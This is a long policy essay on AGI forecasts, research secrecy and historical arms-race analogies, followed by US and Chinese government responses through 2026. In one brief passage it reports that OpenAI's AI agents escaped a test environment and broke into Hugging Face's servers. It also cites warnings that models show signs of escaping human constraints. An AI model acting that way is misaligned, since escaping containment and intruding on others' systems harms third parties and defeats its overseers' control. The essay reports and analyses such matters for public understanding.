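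That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed fission papers before publication. It held back the sensitive ones and promised authors that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks, it controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

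By then France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Secrecy had also become easier. Szilárd had tried in 1939 to hide the idea that a chain reaction might be possible, but by 1940 that idea was public and the physicists were protecting measurements and designs. Still, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, concluded that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

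### What AI organisations tried

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full one because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had trained and released a copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

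OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave people time to study misuse, but it could hardly have slowed a race. OpenAI withheld the weights, but its paper showed from the first day that larger models did better and that even the largest had room to improve. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release then drew more attention to this finding. OpenAI became more secretive afterwards. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an interface that it controlled, and in 2023 it kept GPT-4's size and training method secret, citing both competition and safety.

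The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, announced in 2018 that it would keep new research results private by default. It worried that some of them might help people build AGI faster. It also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without having to decide at each step whether they were safe to share. In 2020 MIRI said that the research begun under this policy had largely failed to meet its hopes. By 2024 it had made public communication and policy its priorities, and it is now one of the most vocal groups warning that superintelligence would be catastrophic. A group can keep its methods private and publicise the danger without contradicting itself. But outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, since they don't know what MIRI withheld.

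As a student in 2019, Connor Leahy trained his own copy of GPT-2 and decided not to release it after discussing the risks with others. He later helped found EleutherAI, a group that released open language models, and then the London company Conjecture. In 2022 Conjecture published a policy for handling information that might speed up AGI, which divided projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only a defined group could know about a private one. As with MIRI, outsiders would not be able to see any success the policy had. Conjecture still published some of its research on how language models work, and Leahy later turned to campaigning against the development of superintelligence.

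### The case against withholding

If rivals will soon find a result anyway, hiding it achieves little. Teams in Paris and at Columbia discovered the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, and the students at Brown took about six months to copy GPT-2. In the autumn of 1945, according to *A tale of openness and secrecy*, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued at the time that there was "no secret to be kept". But the German mistake about carbon lasted long enough to matter. A six-month delay is also worth more if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty, so people with short timelines have a stronger reason to withhold methods.

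Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. If a company says that unpublished results show AGI is near, legislators have to take its word or ignore the claim. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them. An AI company that withholds a method for safety also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

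Secrecy also harms safety research, because researchers can't correct or build on work they haven't seen. Some alignment researchers compromise by keeping a potentially dangerous idea secret until someone else publishes it, then releasing the safety work they have based on it. This gives them a head start if the idea is right, but they may spend years on a wrong idea before anyone points out the mistake.

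If safety researchers concealed their forecasts by saying publicly that AGI was decades away while privately expecting it in three years, people who found out would have good reason to distrust their later warnings. Bostrom uses the term "norm hazard" for the related danger that convenient exceptions to truthfulness can weaken the norm itself. These concerns apply much less to a researcher who openly refuses to describe a method.

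### What outsiders could learn in 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publish trends in AI capabilities. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. It measured length by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Its later updates showed faster growth. These trends give forecasters evidence without telling developers how to train a better model, though they may still attract investors. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that sharing information about what models can do reduces the risks overall, even if it increases investment. He thought that if people underestimate AI now, they may invest more suddenly when they learn what it can do, leaving less time to prepare.

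However, outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release a model with that level of ability for several months. Competitors learned that this was possible, which is an idea hazard, while outside researchers could not test the model. Anyone forecasting only from released models was using old evidence. To learn more, outsiders need companies to let their staff talk about unreleased models.

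In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which led to a public dispute over how much staff may say. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what information was involved.

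Korbak said he was told that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three denied being the source of a leak to the press. They said Balesni had shared material with other companies as part of work on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details first. They also feared that former colleagues no longer knew what they could safely say, since conduct that had been normal a month earlier could now get them fired.

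Without the messages and the policies, outsiders can't judge whether the three broke a rule. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect some information, since an evaluator may need to see technical details that would help a competitor or a hacker. Confidentiality can also help people speak frankly. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve that found members of its rate-setting committee voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are permitted, they will probably avoid some permitted ones, and the evaluator will miss things it was brought in to find.

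## Earlier warnings to governments: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and recombinant DNA

Scientists who want to keep a discovery out of the journals may still want their government to know about it. In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilárd, who had just failed to persuade the French to withhold their fission results, helped Albert Einstein write a warning to President Roosevelt. In the late 1950s, American experts warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States responded to both warnings by building weapons, and each time kept building after it learned that its rival was far behind. In 1974, a group of biologists warned about their own recombinant DNA experiments and asked for a pause, which they got.

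### The letter about uranium

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that physicists could almost certainly set up a nuclear chain reaction in the immediate future. He thought it "much less certain" that this would lead to bombs. A bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, he wrote, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested only that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, look into supplies of uranium ore and find money for experiments, perhaps from private donors.

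Einstein mentioned Germany only at the end of the letter. He wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein didn't ask for a programme to build a bomb, although Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project.

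The government moved slowly (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Roosevelt heard about the letter in October 1939 and set up a committee, which got its first $6,000 the following February. Even Enrico Fermi, who was running the experiments with Szilárd, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In May 1941, scientific reviewers told Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's war research, that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945.

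The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, changed Bush's mind that July. It calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would make an enormous explosion. It also concluded that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. An American review broadly confirmed the physics in November and put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and wrote in March that time was "very much of the essence".

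The Manhattan Project formally began that August, three years after the letter, and cost about $2 billion. It became the standard example of a crash programme, a heavily funded state effort to build a technology before rivals do. Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy and participation may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is plausible for the scientists as a group, but Einstein's letter contributed only a little. Britain would probably have produced the MAUD calculations without it, and those calculations gave officials a weight, a method and a date for a bomb, which Einstein could not provide.

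### What Germany was doing

Germany's uranium project started in September 1939, a month after Einstein's letter. According to the historian Mark Walker, the German and American projects achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. But by then the German army's weapons office had concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and had passed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and expressed doubts about a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to that meeting.

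Speer kept paying for nuclear research but spent far more on the V-2 rocket. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put Germany's wartime spending on nuclear work at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2. According to Walker, Heisenberg had also asked for money by arguing that Germany must continue its research because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. That argument kept the research going but didn't produce a crash programme.

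Historians still dispute how hard the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker argues that they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, because the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and nobody asked them to. Both sides agree that Germany never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

So Germany decided against a full programme about two months before the United States formally began one, and the Manhattan Project never had a rival of similar size. The Allies did not know this. According to Preston (2017), they pieced together small amounts of intelligence from many sources and, fearing the worst, wrongly assumed that Germany was trying to build a bomb. Their fears lasted until 1944, when a US Army mission called ALSOS began searching Europe for German nuclear work.

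The discovery didn't stop the project. Belfield, drawing on Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, says that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over it, late in 1944, and that officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from telling colleagues why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Rotblat later recalled, in IEER's *always the target*, that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. One reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information as Rotblat, and said that people who have put years into a project find it hard to abandon, even when the reason for starting it has gone.

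### Was the 1939 warning reasonable?

Szilárd and Einstein had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. They knew that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, that Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and that Hitler would probably use any weapon he had. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940. They think the chance of success would have been small, but even a small chance that Hitler alone would have atomic bombs justified a great deal of effort to prevent it. Another of Belfield's readers made this argument and accused the essay of hindsight bias. Belfield largely agreed and had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". But he replied that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would still have been useful.

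This defence works well for the letter, because Einstein presented the bomb as a possibility and asked only for research. It works less well for what followed, because the Allies kept treating a German crash programme as likely for two years after Germany had decided against one, and they had built the factories before they could check.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), more than a year before the United States did, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, the Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. If the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs before the United States had many of its own, it might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent any retaliation.

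American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by about mid-1961. The table combines figures from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), Ellsberg's recollections in an interview with The Real News, and the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18* (1963), later published by the State Department.

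| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, about mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate of the agencies | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| August 1961 | Head of Strategic Air Command, as Ellsberg heard it | 1,000 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |
| October 1963 | Joint estimate, looking back | 4 |

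The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs but very poor evidence that it was building them. They had monitored the test flights closely enough to work out the missile's range and probable accuracy. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, admitted in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the evidence on numbers was "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had no choice when the threat was so serious. They expected a large, steady build-up because Soviet leaders had the means and an apparent motive. They had found no firm evidence of missile sites, but this didn't reassure them because they could see so little of the country. *What was the Missile Gap?*, published by the CIA, still calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958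 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one.

The military services' estimates also matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles, gave high figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave low ones. Ellsberg recalled Air Force colleagues calling the low estimates treasonous. In this case the Army and Navy, which had a reason to play down the threat, were closer to the truth, but their estimates were still about twelve times the true number.

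Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at RAND in those years and believed in the missile gap. Belfield quotes him recalling that neither he nor another young economist joined RAND's generous pension plan, because they doubted they would live to collect it. In September 1961, after American satellites had covered all the possible launch sites, someone at the Pentagon told Ellsberg the new figure of four Soviet ICBMs without authorisation. Ellsberg thought this should have overturned the belief that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest, since they had passed up their best chance to gain the ability to strike first.

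According to Ellsberg, officials asked whether the missiles the United States was planning would be enough, and nobody asked whether there might be too many. He said the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could not justify more than about 400 but expected Congress to impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Ellsberg was recalling these conversations decades later, as a committed opponent of nuclear weapons, so his account of people's motives deserves some caution. But the 1963 estimate supports his figure of four.

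That estimate also suggests that the Soviet Union had not simply opted out of the race. By October 1963 it had 105–120 ICBM launchers in operation, at sites where construction had begun before December 1961. Soviet leaders had postponed a large force rather than given one up. Belfield guesses that fear of the gap brought the American build-up forward by about five years, so the fear probably affected the speed of the arms race more than whether it happened.

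### The biologists' pause

By 1973, biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research. They also asked for a government advisory committee and an international meeting.

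Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The four levels of precaution ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at work to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments would also need weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

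They expected to relax the rules as they learned more, and wrote that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, then loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the signers had asked for time to find out whether the danger was real and had not predicted a disaster by any date, so a reassuring answer did not prove them wrong.

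### Comparing the three cases

| | Einstein's letter | Missile gap | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the warners name a rival? | Yes, Germany | Yes, the Soviet Union | No |
| What did they propose? | Research, which became a bomb programme | Building missiles | A pause |
| Who controlled the technology? | University physicists, then the army | The armed forces | University biologists and their funders |
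| Did anyone check on the rival? | Not conclusively until 1944 | Yes, by satellite in 1961 | No |

A pause seems riskier when a warning names a rival. A physicist who stopped work in 1940 would have feared helping Hitler, while a biologist who stopped in 1974 mainly risked losing some months of research. The biologists also gave up their own experiments before asking others to do the same. Company heads who warn about AGI while building it have not done this.

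Once a warning had succeeded, the scientists' control over the research mattered most. The biologists could stop the experiments because they and their colleagues ran them. The physicists lost that power as the army took over the work. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed Szilárd's petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. According to Belfield, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

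Belfield mainly advises checking that a rival is really racing before joining a race. The two weapons cases suggest that the check has to come early. In 1944 and 1961 the United States learned that its rival was not racing but carried on, because by then factories, budgets and careers depended on the programme. In biology, by contrast, nobody checked whether military laboratories were holding back, and during the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield writes that it did so partly because it wrongly assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

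We can't tell from three cases which of these differences produced restraint, because the biologists' case differed from the weapons cases in nearly all of them at once. It also took place in peacetime, before anyone had a product to sell. All three cases are well known, and people retell them because they carry a lesson. Warnings that governments ignored are easier to miss, since they leave no programme for historians to study. A reader objected that Belfield focused on races that turned out to be illusory and drew no lessons from errors in the other direction. After the war, for example, the United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to show which error is more common.

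The comparison with AGI is even weaker when it comes to funding. The Manhattan Project and the Minuteman missiles depended on government funding, so a warning could speed them up only by persuading officials. AI companies can also raise money from investors and customers, who may respond to the same announcement for quite different reasons.

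## How the US and Chinese governments have responded to claims that AGI is near

A government that believed AGI was near could take over AI companies' work, add to their budgets or try to hold back a rival country. Since 2024, several writers and advisers have predicted that the US government will do these things, or urged it to.

A forecast of AGI may have caused an official decision or merely come before it. The forecast is more likely to be a cause if officials cited a date for AGI, or if the decision makes little sense unless AGI is near, and less likely if officials had another good reason to act, such as a new model that could already break into important computer systems.

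### The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length set of essays, in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He wrote that the companies might work for the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing does.

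He argued that a startup could not be left in charge because Chinese spies could easily steal its models, its chief executive would control something like a nuclear arsenal, and competition would push it to skip precautions. He said he was predicting what would happen, not recommending it. But he also wrote that if the project was inevitable, starting early would be better, so the prediction was partly advocacy.

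Aschenbrenner didn't expect forecasts like his own to persuade Washington. He compared AI to the Covid pandemic, which American officials played down in February 2020, weeks before the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars. He thought officials would likewise take AGI seriously only as AI visibly improved and after "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as a model hacking critical systems by itself. He saw the slow response to the 1939 warning about uranium the same way.

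The essays drew attention quickly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed ten of their main points, including a warning that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner soon started an investment fund based on his view of AI, which gave him a financial interest in others accepting that view.

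### The call for a Manhattan Project

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also proposed a government project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and they ranked this among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations. They wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill those orders before others.

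The commissioners gave no date for AGI and defined it in two ways in the same sentence, first as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and then as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could meet the first definition years before the second.

The Commission's evidence showed that China wanted to lead in AI, but not that it was racing to AGI. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014. The chapter also reported that the United States was ahead in most of what AI requires, including models, computing power and advanced chips. It cited one estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

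A journalist who went through the whole report, which is nearly 800 pages long, found that it mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending the programme. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist also pointed out technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. A reader replied that these mistakes had no bearing on whether AGI would matter. The reader doubted that China was racing yet, but thought US behaviour might lead it to start.

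Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, explained the reasoning in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they thought. Asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

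The Commission's proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's prediction, since both involve contracts with companies and a comparison with the Manhattan Project. But that comparison was already familiar. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The commissioners clearly believed that AGI was achievable and that others were pursuing it, but it is much less clear that any forecast of its date influenced them.

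In response, the state newspaper China Daily (2024) cited experts who said the report made Washington look weak and defensive. The newspaper mentioned the AGI programme alongside other measures to put pressure on China, including a proposal to end the country's normal trading status.

### Why a rival might sabotage the project

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticised the Commission's proposal in March 2025 with co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both warned about Chinese AI. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired a national commission that called for much more military spending on AI. Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that January that "America Must Win the AI War".

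*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build superintelligence, because it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished. If the Americans succeeded, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control of the system, it could destroy China along with everyone else.

China would also have the means to sabotage the project. Satellites could find the data centres, and many of the best researchers the project would need are Chinese nationals. Spies could tamper with training data, and hackers could quietly make a training run fail or attack the cooling and power systems. As a last resort, China could fire missiles at the data centres. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

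Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for a monopoly. To make it more stable, they propose that states signal clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They still want the United States to compete by making its own chips and adopting AI in its armed forces.

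The deterrent works only if the rival believes that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. A government that thinks AGI is decades away has no reason to risk a war over a data centre. If it comes to believe an American company is two years from superintelligence, it has a reason to attack even if the company is wrong, so an announcement could make the company a target. Private projects face this danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", although a government programme that openly aimed to win would make American intentions much harder to deny.

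### The case against race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had raised concerns about this kind of language years earlier in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which examined the dangers of talking about an AI race and of actually having one. These dangers included less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk reflected some real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China setting ambitious national goals, but suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

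In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. In their view, the government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. They saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

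He has called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. There is some evidence that the rhetoric has weakened the position of people in China who favour caution. Transformer reports an account from Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A Chinese participant there complained about the first line of the US government's new AI plan, which declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, and Transformer's history draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two accounts are not independent.

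The same history contains the best evidence that belief in AGI has changed American policy. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Transformer, the administration acted partly out of concern that AGI was coming and that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. Several people who worked on the policy came from research groups that took this possibility seriously. The controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement over it can't explain them. After the release, the idea that AGI would suddenly arrive in the near future spread further within the administration.

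The chip controls slowed a rival instead of speeding up American work, so they were not a crash programme. But the Commission found that they had spurred China's chip industry to develop faster and spend much more. American fears about AGI may therefore have sped up Chinese technology, even though Chinese leaders didn't share them. It is hard to tell by how much, because China had wanted to make its own chips for years and the United States also had reasons unrelated to AGI for restricting China's access to chips.

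### What the Trump administration did

Donald Trump kept describing AI as a race but brought in advisers who doubted that AGI was near. In July 2025 he said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). Transformer reported that Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology instead of China's, a goal that a government can pursue without expecting AGI soon.

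The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, came closest to the Commission's proposal in its language. His order described a race for "global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register). But the aim was to use AI for science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gave the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research. The department would build a shared AI platform using federal computing resources, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it even from most of Congress, whereas Trump's order told his science adviser to look for opportunities to work with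 scientists abroad (House Republican Policy Committee, 2025).

The next major action, in June 2026, had a more specific cause. In April, Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos but held back its general release because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described the concern that followed in Washington and Brussels. Trump nearly signed an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off, fearing that it could weaken America's technological lead, and signed a revised one on 2 June, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) and Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

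The order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government had taken more control over AI than in any earlier action, but it used that control to delay releases rather than to direct research and try to speed it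 up, as it would have in a crash programme.

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 look like a reversal. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as wanting America to keep leading in superintelligence, "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the task force.

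Trump could hold both positions, believing that superintelligence would be enormously powerful while dismissing the danger. In the models described earlier, a state with that combination of beliefs has the strongest reason to race. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails, then told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His words about the Industrial Revolution suggest that he had heard other people's claims about AI, but they concern how important AI will be, not when it will arrive.

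The table compares these actions with the Manhattan Project.

| | Federal money for building AI | Who directs the work | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $2 billion, for the bomb | The army, using contractors | Near total |
| Commission's proposal, 2024 | Contracts over several years, with no total given | Companies, under government contract | Not specified |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | No new appropriation, since only Congress can make one | Energy Department, for its science platform | Public, with possible foreign partners |
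| Order of June 2026 | None | Companies, with government testing | Classified tests |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | No budget in ABC News' first report | Companies, while the task force coordinates agencies | Publicly announced, with few details |

Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP, which would be $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy. None of the three actions since 2025 committed close to that much. But American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so the government could encourage a race just by not interfering.

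### How China has responded

Chinese policy has mostly treated AI as a tool for the economy. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national plan for AI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The heads of some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their US rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

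These plans are public, and a government could leave a secret programme out of them. Computing power is harder to hide, and Transformer reported no concerted effort to centralise it. Chinese companies were also giving away some of their best models in 2025, so there was nothing like the halt in publication that alerted Flerov in 1942.

*AI 2027*, the American scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, predicted that this would change. In its section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. Chinese coverage of the scenario in 2025 often left out this part, along with the race with the United States and DeepCent, the fictional company that leads the Chinese effort, and concentrated on technical and philosophical questions. Censorship or editors' caution could explain the omissions, so they are weak evidence of what officials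 believed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects about 15 months later, a development it called "China Wakes Up". In August 2026, its forecasters concluded that this had not yet happened. They wrote that they were not experts on China but would probably have heard about a consolidation. Their check may have come slightly too early. They estimated that AI progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and at 75% the consolidation would come after 20 months, in December 2026. But political decisions may not keep pace with technical progress, and the forecasters had no special information about whether China had a secret programme.

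The strongest sign of a change in official thinking came that November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

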